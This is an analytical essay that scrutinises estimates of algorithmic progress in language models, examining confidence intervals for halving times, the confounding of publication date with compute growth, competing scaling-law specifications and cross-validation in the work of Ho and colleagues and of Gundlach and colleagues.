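Fieller's theorem is the standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a ratio whose denominator may be zero. Fieller gave the fullest account of it in 1954. It applies to the ratio of two estimates, a and b, whose errors are roughly normal (they follow a bell curve). Let v_a and v_b be the variances of the estimates (their standard errors squared), and let v_ab be their covariance, which measures how much their errors vary together.

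The theorem avoids dividing one uncertain number by another. Instead, it tests each possible value r of the true ratio. If r is correct, the true value of a − r × b is zero, so the estimated value should be close to zero, given its variance of v_a − 2r × v_ab + r² × v_b. The 95% confidence set consists of every r that satisfies

(a − r × b)² ≤ 1.96² × (v_a − 2r × v_ab + r² × v_b)

This is a quadratic inequality in r. If b is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the solution is a finite interval. Otherwise, it has no upper or lower limit and includes all values except a gap in the middle or, when the data are even less informative, all values.

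For example, the preprint's coefficients give a halving time for data alone of (β_data/β_year) × ln 2. The estimate of the denominator, β_year, is 0.036, only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, while the estimate of β_data is 0.040 with a standard error of 0.011, about 3.6 standard errors from zero. Ho and colleagues do not report the covariance, so this example assumes that it is zero. The inequality then holds for any halving time of 3.0 months or more, with no upper limit. It also holds for values of −36 months or below, which mean that data requirements doubled every three years or more slowly. The excluded values are halving times shorter than 3 months and doubling times shorter than three years.

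Fieller's set excludes halving times near zero months, which represent extremely fast change, while the reported interval for non-transformers, from −30.6 to 34.8 months, includes them. As a growth rate, Fieller's set is a single range from −0.34 to 4.0 doublings of data efficiency a year.

A method that always gives two finite ends can seem to rule out slow progress when the data don't. For example, a common approximation for the standard error of a halving time in months is 12 × (standard error of g)/g², where g is growth in doublings a year. If g is 1.5 with a standard error of 0.8, the data are compatible with zero growth, but the approximation gives a standard error of 4.3 months and a 95% interval of −0.4 to 16.4 months for the halving time.

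According to *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007), Gleser and Hwang, Koschat, and Hwang have shown that any method that cannot produce unbounded intervals for a ratio can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. A "95%" interval from such a method could contain the true ratio far less than 95% of the time. The worst cases occur when the true denominator is close to zero, which for a halving time means slow progress.

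Taking percentiles of growth rates follows the same logic as Fieller's theorem. In the invented example, the numerator is exactly 12, and Fieller's inequality holds when the growth rate 12/T lies within 1.96 standard errors of 1.5. It therefore gives the same answer as converting the interval for growth, a halving time of 3.9 months or longer.

With real coefficients, a growth rate is a ratio, β_year/β_data for data and α_year/α_param for parameters. The advantage is that the denominators are now the scaling exponents, which are clearly different from zero in the full dataset. In a small subset, an exponent could also come close to zero in some resamples, and the growth rate would jump to very large positive or negative values. Percentiles of growth rates would still put the draws in the right order, but the interval could be very wide or its coverage could differ from the stated level.

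Fieller's theorem avoids this, but it assumes that the errors are normal, and the bootstrap draws in the published version are noticeably skewed even when expressed as growth rates. The median of 6.1 months corresponds to 2.0 doublings a year, with 90% bounds 0.9 below and 1.7 above. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* extends Fieller's method to a much wider class of distributions and derives from this a simple bootstrap procedure for ratios, which could be applied to the data and parameter ratios separately. Fieller's theorem does not directly cover the combined growth rate, because it is a sum of two ratios with different denominators. The simplest approach for the combined rate is a bootstrap that resamples whole papers several thousand times and reports the percentiles of the growth rate before converting them into months.

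## Separating a time trend from growth in compute

The confidence interval for the halving time would be wide even with thousands of bootstrap draws and correctly ordered percentiles, mainly because language models grew larger over the same years in which their algorithms improved. A 2022 model has a lower loss than a 2014 model partly because its developers had better methods and partly because they used far more compute, and the fit has to divide the improvement between date and scale. Ho and colleagues list the difficulty of separating these two contributions among the limitations of their work. Because of this difficulty, specifications that fit almost equally well can also give quite different halving times.

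### Algorithmic doublings per year

A simple power law shows how much the division matters. Suppose that loss depends only on training compute C and publication date Y:

L = A × C^(−α) × e^(−λ × (Y − Y₀))

The exponent α sets how quickly loss falls as compute grows, and λ is the rate at which loss falls each year at fixed compute. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln A − α × ln C − λ × (Y − Y₀)

Each doubling of compute lowers ln L by b = α × ln 2. If developers double their compute g times a year, larger training runs lower ln L by b × g a year, and better algorithms lower it by another λ. The total yearly fall in ln L, called d, is therefore

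d = b × g + λ

Dividing by b converts the algorithmic part into doublings of compute:

algorithmic doublings per year = λ/b = d/b − g

Here d/b is the growth of effective compute in doublings a year, and subtracting the physical growth g leaves the part due to algorithms. The halving time in months is 12 divided by the result. (An estimate based on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete uses the same subtraction.)

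For example, if physical compute doubles twice a year (g = 2) and d/b is 3.5, algorithms supply 1.5 doublings a year, a halving time of 8 months. The table shows how these results change if the true scaling exponent differs from the one the analyst used, while the observed fall in loss and the growth in compute stay the same.

| True scaling exponent | d/b | Algorithmic doublings a year | Halving time |
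|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 4.4 | 2.4 | 5 months |
| As assumed | 3.5 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| 20% higher | 2.9 | 0.9 | 13 months |
| 75% higher | 2.0 | 0 | none |

In this illustration, varying the exponent from 25% lower to 23% higher gives halving times between 4.5 and about 14 months, almost the same range as the preprint's 95% interval.

The inputs are invented, but they are close to the preprint's results, which give a d/b of about 3.4 if physical compute doubles twice a year. A 20% error in the exponents is not large compared with the preprint's standard errors, which are 28% of the estimate for β_data and 32% for α_param, although errors in the two could partly cancel.

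A small proportional error in the exponent becomes a larger proportional error in the rate of algorithmic progress. If a is the number of algorithmic doublings a year and g is the number of doublings of physical compute, the error grows by a factor of about 1 + g/a, which is 2.3 in the illustration. The factor would be 1 if physical compute had not grown, so the rapid growth of training runs makes algorithmic progress harder to measure. An error in g changes a by the same amount in the opposite direction. If compute doubled 2.3 times a year instead of 2, the halving time would be 10 months instead of 8.

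Ho and colleagues fitted a version of this simple power law to their data (specification 18) and got an exponent of only 0.004, so doubling compute lowered the loss by less than 0.3%. With an exponent this low, growth in scale explained almost none of the improvement. The rest was attributed to the date, which gave a halving time of roughly 1 to 5 months. Ho and colleagues consider this implausible and blame the formula, which treats a model with one parameter and 10^24 training tokens as equal to one with a trillion of each.

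### Estimating the exponent from models of the same date

Suppose that every model published in a given month used the same compute, and that this amount doubled exactly twice a year. Date and compute would then carry the same information. Any exponent would fit the data equally well, because a change in λ could offset any change in the exponent, so the halving time could not be estimated from the data.

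The fit can estimate the exponent only from models that used more or less compute than usual for their date. In an ordinary linear regression, the variance of the estimated exponent is proportional to 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between date and the logarithm of compute. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is 2.3 times as large as it would be if the two were uncorrelated.

About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range of more than four orders of magnitude, and some recent models are small. But Ho and colleagues think it unlikely that early researchers trained language models with very large amounts of compute. The dataset therefore lacks the most useful comparison, a model with 2014 algorithms and 2022 levels of compute. The formula fills that gap by assuming that the exponents measured elsewhere also apply to such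 a model.

Comparing large and small models of the same date also works only if both use equally good algorithms. Parker Whitfill's criticism concerns this assumption. In the simple power law, the effect depends on which developers use the most compute:

- If developers with better algorithms use less compute than their rivals, small models look unusually good. The fitted exponent is too low, and algorithmic progress seems faster than it was.
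- If developers with better algorithms use more compute, the fitted exponent is too high, and algorithmic progress seems slower than it was.

In the illustration above, the ninefold slowdown at the upper end of Whitfill's estimate would require a true exponent only about 60% higher than the fitted one. More data would not remove this kind of error, because developers would also have chosen the size of each additional model.

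### Where the time trend enters the formula

The simple power law has one time trend. Ho and colleagues' formula has a parameter term and a data term, and they tried several arrangements in which date affects one or both. The table shows the yearly fall each arrangement would need to produce the preprint's halving time of 8.7 months, using the preprint's scaling exponents and a well-balanced model.

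| Specifications | Where date enters | Yearly fall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | Both terms, with separate rates | 0.4% in the parameter term, 3.6% in the data term |
| 2 and 8 | Data term only | 3.8% |
| 3 and 9 | Parameter term only | 6.5% |
| 12 | Both terms, with one shared rate | 2.4% |
| 14 | Neither term, but the scaling exponents change over time | not comparable |
| 15 | Both terms, and the scaling exponents also change | not comparable |

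Specifications 1 to 3 use the same constants for all benchmarks, and specifications 7 to 9 use separate constants for each. Ho and colleagues call specification 12 "Hicks-neutral", an economics term for technical progress that raises output by the same proportion whatever the mix of inputs. The shared rate applies to the two loss terms, not to the inputs. Because the scaling exponents differ, a 2.4% yearly fall in each term means effective parameters grow by about 43% a year and effective data by about 83%.

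The first four arrangements can all give the same halving time because only the total fall in loss matters for a well-balanced model. The data term makes up 63% of that model's loss and the parameter term 37%, so either a 3.8% fall in the data term alone or a 6.5% fall in the parameter term alone lowers the total by 2.4%.

The arrangements predict different effects for a badly balanced model. If the parameter term makes up 80% of the loss, a year of progress lowers the loss by 0.8% with the trend in the data term only, 1.0% with separate rates, 2.4% with the shared rate and 5.2% with the trend in the parameter term only. The dataset contains many badly balanced models, but its losses are too noisy to identify the right arrangement. In the preprint, specifications 7, 8, 9 and 12 predict left-out losses almost equally well.

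This also explains why neither trend is statistically significant on its own, although their sum is positive in about 95% of the bootstrap draws. A refit that lowers β_year by 0.010 can keep the loss of a well-balanced model the same by raising α_year by about 0.017, so the errors in the two trends largely cancel.

This cancellation does not remove the uncertainty about the scaling exponents. If the true exponents are higher than the fitted ones, larger models account for more of the fall in loss and the two trends together account for less, however the fit divides the remainder between them.

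### Scaling exponents that change over time

New algorithms could also make each doubling of compute more useful, which would appear in the formula as a higher exponent. In specification 14, date enters only in this way. The exponent for parameters becomes

α_param + α_rate × ln Y

and the exponent for data changes in the same way. Specification 15 combines changing exponents with the usual time trends.

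Ho and colleagues concluded that changes in the exponents had a negligible effect. In specification 15, the usual trends accounted for nearly all the progress. In specification 14, the fitted rates of change were only about 0.001 to 0.01, and it predicted losses roughly as well as formulas with no algorithmic progress.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the small fitted rates may reflect how the team wrote and fitted the formula rather than a lack of change in the exponents. The paper defines Y as the year. If that means the calendar year, ln Y rises by only about 0.0055 between 2012 and 2023, so a rate of 0.01 changes an exponent by about 0.00005. Raising an exponent by 0.02 would need a rate of nearly 4, and the penalty on large coefficients discourages a rate that large. In the published version, specification 14 predicts left-out losses considerably better without the penalty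 than with even the smallest penalty.

### Looking for a break in the trend

These specifications all assume that algorithms improved at a constant rate from 2012 to 2023. To check this, Ho and colleagues took the preferred statistical model, added a variable that is 0 for AI models published before a chosen year and 1 for later ones, and estimated a halving time for each period. They repeated the test with cut-offs at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020.

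The median halving time was shorter after every cut-off, but usually only slightly. Only the 2017 cut-off showed a pronounced difference. Ho and colleagues find no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and call their approach "statistically under-powered", meaning it could easily miss a smaller change.

A change in 2017 is plausible because the transformer appeared that year. But if progress had sped up sharply at the start of 2017, there should also have been a clear difference with the 2016 and 2018 cut-offs, because most models would still have been on the correct side. The data before 2017 are sparse, and a few unusual early models could have produced the result. Splitting the data also leaves fewer models and a shorter period on each side, which makes it harder to separate the effect of date from the effect of scale.

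A change in the growth of compute can also look like a change in algorithmic progress. Suppose that algorithms improve by a steady 1.5 doublings a year while growth in physical compute rises from 1 doubling a year to 3. If the analyst's exponent is 20% too low, the halving time appears to fall from 5.6 to 4.6 months. If it is 20% too high, the halving time appears to rise from 11 to 16 months. This matters in practice because Ho and colleagues show a sharp increase in the growth of physical compute around 2018 and 2019.

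In the preprint, better efficiency accounts for about 41% of the fall in perplexity between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM (long short-term memory network, a widely used type of recurrent network), but only about 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. The smaller share could mean that algorithmic progress slowed after the transformer. Ho and colleagues prefer the explanation that compute grew faster, partly because the break test shows no slowdown after the 2018 cut-off. But the test has too little power to rule out a moderate slowdown.

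### Training old and new designs side by side

Experiments can avoid the correlation between date and scale, because a researcher can train an old design today with any amount of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this with small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025). One of them, Neil Thompson, also co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues. The figures here come from a later revision, which cites work from September 2026.

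Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute-equivalent gain of each innovation, which is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. A constant halving time implies that this gain is the same for small and large training runs, but they allowed it to change with the amount of compute.

In their first set of experiments, they changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2 times:

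- A newer activation function, the simple operation that a network applies between layers, gave 1.17 times.
- A newer way of encoding the position of each token gave 1.44 times.
- A newer method of normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, gave 1.87 times.
- AdamW, a standard method for adjusting the parameters during training, gave 1.67 times over a simpler method.
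- The schedule for reducing the size of the adjustments made a difference of less than 5%.

The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same loss, a smaller gain than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, raises the total gain to about 76 times. Ho and colleagues calculated a gain of 22,000 times, which is about 290 times larger.

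A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, so these were very weak models. To test whether the gains grow with scale, the team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with 2017-style components and 0.067 for the LSTM.

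The components added since 2017 therefore barely changed the exponent, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers raised it considerably. According to the fitted exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The measured advantage also grows, from 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3 to 29 times at a loss of 4.4.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical notable training run in 2023. They calculated a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM, made up of three parts:

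- Replacing LSTMs with transformers gave 352 times.
- Dividing compute better between parameters and data gave 3.7 times. This was the change from the recommendations of Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, who put most additional compute into parameters, to those of Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022.
- All the other innovations together gave 2.6 times.

The first two gains grow with compute and together account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that the steady growth of compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress.

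Suppose that loss follows the simple power law, that no algorithm improved after the transformer, and that compute doubled twice a year. With the transformer's exponent, larger training runs explain the whole fall in loss, and algorithmic progress is zero. An analyst who used the LSTM's exponent would find a d/b of 2 × 0.093/0.067, or 2.8, and would report 0.8 algorithmic doublings a year, a halving time of about 15 months, even though no algorithm had improved. A fit with one exponent for all designs could produce a smaller error of the same kind.

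### Comparing the totals

Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360 times falls short of the 22,000 times by a factor of 6.5. They suggest that better data, better tokenizers, errors in their exponents or many small innovations they did not test could explain the gap. The estimates they cite from the literature, up to 3 times for data and 1.68 times for tokenizers, would close most of it, but they left both out of the total because they consider them highly uncertain.

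The two totals may not cover the same period. Gundlach and colleagues give 2012 to 2023 for both, but Ho and colleagues calculated theirs for 2014 to 2023. At a halving time of 8 months, eleven years of progress would improve efficiency about 93,000-fold, which is about 28 times the 3,360-fold total. The shorter period is defensible because the innovations in the 3,360-fold total date from 2017 or later.

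The two teams also disagree about how much of the gain came from the transformer. For training runs of 10^22 FLOP, Ho and colleagues' published median estimate is 8.4-fold, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate 352-fold at a similar scale. For runs of 10^25 FLOP, Ho and colleagues' median estimate is 7.2-fold in the preprint and 9.6-fold in the published version. Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the transformer, but that number comes from a 2020 translation experiment that Ho and colleagues cite.

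Much of this difference comes from the formulas. To estimate the transformer's gain, Ho and colleagues assumed that it lowers loss by a fixed percentage at every scale, with the same exponents as older designs. Any advantage that grows with scale must then appear elsewhere in the fit, and it can appear as part of the time trend because later transformers are usually larger. They also tried separate exponents for transformers in specification 13. In the published version, that specification predicts left-out losses slightly better than the preferred model.

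Estimates differ less on the gain from how compute is divided between parameters and data. Ho and colleagues put it at 1.75 to 4 times in the preprint and 1.25 to 1.6 times in the published version. Replacing the 3.7 in Gundlach and colleagues' total with 1.6 would lower that total to about 1,450 times.

### The extrapolation's own sensitivity

The experiments used about 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation to 1.3 × 10^22 covers around five orders of magnitude. In an appendix, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. When they instead kept the power law's coefficient fixed, which also changes the predicted losses within the measured range, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times.

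| Estimate | Total gain | Period | Average halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, tested innovations only | 7.9× | 2012–2023 | 44 months |
| Small models, with estimates from other papers | 76× | 2012–2023 | 21 months |
| Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, exponent gap 25% smaller | 485× | 2012–2023 | 15 months |
| Extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 3,360× | 2012–2023 | 11 months |
| Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, exponent gap 25% larger | 35,860× | 2012–2023 | 9 months |
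| Ho and colleagues | 22,000× | 2014–2023 | 7.5 months |

The experiments therefore do not rule out the total Ho and colleagues calculated. They replace uncertainty about date and scale with uncertainty about how far a measured exponent applies beyond the experiments.

The statistical error in the fitted exponents is at most 0.001, which is small compared with the gap of about 0.0065 between them. Experimental choices matter more. Hoffmann and colleagues used different data and a different tokenizer and found an exponent of 0.154 for transformers, far above the 0.093 in these experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that more extensive tuning could improve the LSTM's exponent and narrow the gap. But they trained all their models on sequences of only 128 tokens, and longer sequences could widen the gap because transformers may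 handle long texts better than recurrent networks do.

The evidence is much stronger for a difference in exponents than for any particular total. The team trained both designs on the same data and tuned the learning rate for each, so differences in publication date or laboratory can't explain the result.

### Consequences for a constant halving time

If the gain from an innovation grows with compute, the halving time depends on how much compute is used. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved efficiency only about 20-fold in total, or one halving roughly every 30 months, compared with a 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years. A laboratory with a small budget would have gained less from better algorithms than from better chips, while the largest developers gained thousands-fold from better algorithms.

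The halving time also depends on the older design used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with an LSTM, the models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year, which is a halving time of 17 months. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so there is no halving time.

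This matters for forecasts of when a capability will become cheap. The LSTM comparison shows how much compute today's results would have needed with 2012 methods, but not how quickly the compute needed to match today's transformers will fall. Developers have already switched to transformers, so only improvements over current methods can reduce that requirement.

The two explanations also lead to different forecasts if physical compute stops growing. Under a time trend like the one Ho and colleagues fitted, the compute needed for a given result would keep halving about every 8 months. If most of the measured progress came from existing algorithms working better at larger scale, progress would slow sharply until researchers found another design with a higher exponent. These possibilities are hard to distinguish using data from 2012 to 2023, because compute grew rapidly throughout.

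## Choosing the form of the scaling law

Researchers can fit many scaling laws to the same dataset, and each gives its own halving time. Ho and colleagues wrote 20 specifications and compared them by cross-validation, which scores a specification by how well it predicts data left out of the fit. The comparison gives good evidence that publication date belongs in the formula, but much weaker evidence about the rest of it.

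### Leave-one-out cross-validation

Adding coefficients to a formula never worsens its fit to the data, even if they only follow accidents of the sample. A fairer test uses language models that played no part in the fit. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the team repeated three steps for every language model in the dataset:

1. Remove the language model.
2. Fit the specification to all the others.
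3. Predict the removed model's loss and square the error.

Each specification's score is the average of its squared errors, and lower is better. Coefficients that only fit noise make the predictions in step 3 worse, so the test penalizes needless complexity.

The team also varied the regularization, which is a penalty on large coefficients. Each fit minimizes

mean squared error + δ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

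The regularization strength, δ, sets the size of the penalty, which shrinks the coefficients as δ rises and sets the least useful ones to exactly zero. The team tried six values of δ, from 0 to 0.02, with each of 15 candidate specifications. With about 230 language models, these 90 combinations required more than 20,000 fits. The team scored another five specifications only for comparison.

The table gives the lowest error that some of the specifications reached at any δ.

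| Specification | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| 7: the preferred model | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| 10: like 7, with separate time trends for each benchmark | 0.0485 | 0.0422 |
| 13: like 7, with separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
| 16: like 7, without a time trend | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |
| 17: like 13, without a time trend | 0.0641 | 0.0567 |
| 18: total compute only, with a time trend | 0.7205 | 0.0554 |

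Removing the time trend from the preferred model raises its error by 30% in the preprint and 35% in the published version. Later language models performed better than earlier ones with the same number of parameters and amount of training data, but the date can be a proxy for anything that changed steadily, including the quality of the training text.

The candidates with an ordinary time trend, which exclude specification 18, differ little in error. In the preprint, the preferred model has an error of 0.0486 and the best has 0.0485. Their typical errors in predicted loss are 0.2204 and 0.2202. Changing only δ moves the preferred model's error between 0.0486 and 0.0505, a range about 20 times as wide as the gap between the two models.

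The gap is larger in the published version, at about 10% (0.0468 against 0.0422). (A footnote gives the preferred model's error as 0.048, which is its value at a δ of 0.0025.) If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, a score based on 230 independent language models has a standard error of about 9%. Both specifications predict the same language models, so some of this noise cancels when they are compared. Ho and colleagues do not report how much, so it is unclear whether the gap is real.

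Some scores also jump more than a small change in δ should cause. In the published version, specification 11, which has separate exponents for each benchmark, scores 0.144 with no penalty and 0.046 with the smallest penalty. Perhaps a few badly predicted language models dominate the average, or the fitting routine sometimes stops before it reaches the best coefficients. In either case, differences in the third decimal place mean little.

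### The reasons for choosing specification 7

Ho and colleagues prefer specification 7 to specification 10, although specification 10 has the lowest error in both versions. They say specification 7 predicts essentially as well, has fewer coefficients, and is easier to interpret because it gives a single rate of algorithmic progress instead of one for each benchmark.

The claim about prediction was fair for the preprint, where specification 7 had the second-lowest error of the 15 candidates. In the published version, ten candidates have a lower error than specification 7, although it is fifth in the same paper's chart of specifications ordered by cross-validation performance.

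The number of coefficients is a reasonable tiebreaker, but cross-validation already penalizes coefficients that don't help. The paper says specification 7 has two fewer coefficients, but the formulas it lists have 10 and 14, a difference of four. A single rate is easier to interpret, but that doesn't make it more accurate. If progress differed between benchmarks, the single rate is a kind of average.

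### Similar predictions, different halving times

Two specifications can predict loss almost equally well and still disagree about the halving time. Suppose, as an invented example, that physical compute doubles twice a year and that two analysts fit these formulas:

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss per doubling of compute | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Fall in loss per year at fixed compute | 2.4% | 1.4% |
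| Total fall per year for a typical model | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Halving time | 8.5 months | 19 months |

The two formulas predict different losses only for language models that used unusually much or little compute for their date. For a model with ten times the usual compute, the predictions differ by about 1.7%, or 0.06 if the loss is 3.5. This difference is hard to detect because the typical prediction error is 0.22.

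If A's formula were exactly right and language models typically differed tenfold from the trend, B's formula would raise the mean squared error from 0.0486 to about 0.0520. In the preprint, the lowest errors of the candidates with an ordinary time trend range from 0.0485 to 0.0537. B's formula, with a halving time more than twice as long, would therefore raise the error by less than the gap between the best and worst of these candidates.

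Cross-validation has this weakness because it tests only the combinations of date and scale in the dataset. A halving time depends on recent language models that reach old results with much less compute, and the dataset has few of these. The test would also have been stricter if the team had removed whole papers. When they removed one language model, up to two others from the same paper stayed in the fit and probably helped to predict its loss.

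### Adding an irreducible loss

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues includes E, the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Nobody can predict every next word of a text with certainty, so E should be above zero. Gundlach and colleagues estimated E at 1.9 for the web text in their experiments. The preferred model sets E to zero, and Ho and colleagues checked this choice by refitting with a separate E for each benchmark.

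| Version | Without E | With E |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 95% interval | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 8.8 months (4.2 to 18.7) |
| Published version, 90% interval | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) | 5.4 months (2.4 to 10.8) |

The median rises slightly in the preprint and falls slightly in the published version. The upper bound of the preprint's interval changes most, from 14.3 to 18.7 months. The team concludes that leaving out E does not affect the estimated rate of progress.

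But the refit did not produce a realistic E. For WikiText-103, the estimate is 0.000 in both the preprint and the published version, which would mean that a large enough language model could predict every word of Wikipedia perfectly. For WikiText-2, it is −0.044 in the preprint and −0.111 in the published version, which is impossible because a loss cannot be negative. The check therefore compares a formula without E to a formula with an E close to zero.

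There is a better reason to think E matters little for the halving time. Suppose a language model has a loss of 3.5, doubling its compute lowers the loss by 0.06, and a year of algorithmic progress lowers it by 0.09. A year of progress is then worth 1.5 doublings, so the halving time is 8 months whatever the value of E. The scaling exponent does depend on E. If E is zero, a doubling removes 1.7% of the loss and the exponent is 0.025. If E is 1.9, only 1.6 of the loss can be removed, so the same doubling removes 3.8% of the removable loss and the exponent is 0.055.

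A realistic E could still change the halving time indirectly. It makes the benefit of more compute shrink as models grow, which could change how the fit divides the improvement between date and scale.

### Separate exponents for transformers

Specification 13 gives transformers their own α_param and β_data, while all language models share the same constants and time trends. Its error was higher than the preferred model's at every δ in the preprint, but corrections to the data made it lower at every δ in the published version.

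The same reversal appears in the specifications without a time trend. Separate exponents raise the lowest error from 0.0631 to 0.0641 in the preprint but reduce it from 0.0629 to 0.0567 in the published version. The corrected data therefore give some support to Gundlach and colleagues' finding that transformers have a higher scaling exponent than LSTMs. The published main text still states that the preferred model outperforms specifications 13 to 15 in cross-validation, which was true of the preprint.

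If each design has its own scaling exponent, there is no longer a single halving time. If the time trends are the same, the halving time is proportional to the exponent, because a design that gains more from each doubling of compute needs fewer doublings to match a year of progress. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the modern transformer's exponent was 39% higher than the LSTM's. If the halving time for LSTMs were 8 months, a difference of that size would make it 11 months for transformers.

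Specification 13 also makes the strong assumption that transformers have no advantage over older designs at the smallest scale. Its exponents multiply ln(N/N₀) and ln(D/D₀), where N₀ and D₀ are the smallest values in the dataset. Both logarithms are zero at those values, so the transformer's advantage can only appear as models grow. To estimate the value of the transformer, Ho and colleagues instead assumed that it lowers loss by the same percentage at every scale. None of their 20 specifications includes both a fixed advantage and one that grows, although the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest both.

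### Using only total compute

Specification 18 is the simplest formula with a time trend. It replaces the parameter and data terms with one term for total compute C, which is about 6ND:

L = exp[a − α_year × (Y − Y₀) − α_compute × ln(C/C₀)]

C₀ is the reference value of compute, and a is a separate constant for each benchmark, so the formula has five coefficients, half as many as the preferred model. In the preprint, it gave the scaling exponent of 0.004 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.012) and the halving time of about 1 to 5 months that Ho and colleagues consider implausible. They give two reasons to think the formula is wrong.

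The compute-only formula does not account for parameters and data being complements. In the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, adding parameters without adding data cannot lower the loss below E + B/D^β. In the compute-only formula, adding parameters alone lowers the loss toward E. The compute-only formula therefore predicts the same loss for a badly balanced model as for a well-balanced one with the same compute and date.

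This objection is correct in principle, but its effect within the dataset is small. With the preprint's coefficients, a language model whose ratio of parameters to tokens is 100 times the optimal ratio has a loss 0.7% higher than a well-balanced model with the same compute. If the ratio is 100,000 times too high, the loss is about 4% higher. The typical prediction error is around 6% at a loss of 3.5, so the data contain little information about complementarity.

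Their other reason is that the loss falls too steeply in the compute-only formula. If N and D are equal and both formulas have the same exponent α, the loss falls as N^(−α) in the two-term formula but as N^(−2α) in the compute-only formula, because compute grows with the square of N. With an α of 0.05, raising N from a million to a trillion halves the loss in the two-term formula and cuts it by three quarters in the compute-only formula. Ho and colleagues argue that the fitted exponent in the compute-only formula is very small to compensate.

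The fit does need a smaller exponent for compute, but only by a factor of two. If α is 0.05 for N and D separately, an exponent of 0.025 for compute gives exactly the same curve and halving time in this example. The steepness argument therefore doesn't explain an exponent of 0.004 or why the halving time would be much shorter.

### The compute-only formula's improved score

The preprint also had strong evidence against the compute-only formula. The formula's prediction error was 0.72, about 15 times that of the preferred model, and Ho and colleagues wrote that it performed "far worse than any of the other models".

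An error that large suggests a failed fit. The preferred model accounts for about 91% of the variation in loss with an error of 0.0486, so the total variation is about 0.54. Predicting the average loss for every language model would therefore give an error of about 0.54. The compute-only formula had a larger error, even though setting its exponent and time trend to zero would have brought its predictions close to the average. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the code or a fitting routine that stopped too early.

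In the published version, the error is 0.055, a thirteenth of the earlier value and 18% above the preferred model's error. It is lower than the errors of both specifications without a time trend at every δ, and lower than that of specification 14, in which only the exponents change over time, at five of the six values of δ. But Ho and colleagues still say this specification is far worse than all the others, which their table now contradicts.

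They also repeat the exponent of 0.004 and its interval unchanged, even though the corrected data moved the preferred model's halving time from 8.4 to 6.1 months. The exponent is hard to reconcile with the new score. It implies that loss differs by only about 4% between training runs of 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP on the same date. Combined with a halving time of 1 to 5 months, it also implies that loss falls by only 0.7% to 3.3% a year at fixed compute. Effects this weak could hardly account for about 90% of the variation in loss, which an error of 0.055 requires.

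The published exponent and halving time therefore probably come from the preprint's failed fit, while the score comes from a later fit that worked. This is somewhat uncertain because the appendix includes an irreducible loss in its text but omits it from its list of specifications. A formula with a tiny exponent could fit better if it had a free constant, even a negative one.

The published version therefore no longer gives a good empirical reason to exclude the compute-only formula. That formula has half as many coefficients as the preferred specification and now predicts nearly as well, and simplicity was one of the reasons for choosing specification 7 over specification 10. An exponent of 0.004 would still be a good reason for exclusion, because it is far below any exponent measured in experiments, but it may not come from the formula that received the new score.

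Anyone could settle this by rerunning the published code and converting the new coefficients into a halving time. If the result is still 1 to 5 months, a formula with a respectable predictive record supports much faster progress than the headline estimate implies. If it is closer to 8 months, the compute-only formula supports the headline estimate.

### Comparison with earlier scaling exponents

Ho and colleagues compared their exponents with those from two well-known studies of scaling. In their own fit, loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/20. They give an exponent of about −0.048 for Kaplan and colleagues and about −0.3 for Hoffmann and colleagues. They expected to match Hoffmann because their formula is based on Hoffmann's law, but their exponent was much closer to Kaplan's.

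These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Hoffmann's 0.3 describes what happens when only parameters or only data grow. If a developer divides compute well between the two, the exponent for compute is

α × β/(α + β)

This exponent is about 0.15 for Hoffmann's law, in line with the 0.154 that Gundlach and colleagues cite. For Ho and colleagues' law, it is 0.025 in the preprint and 0.022 in the published version. Their figure of 1/20 lies between their separate exponents for parameters and data. Compared on the same basis, their exponent is about half of Kaplan's.

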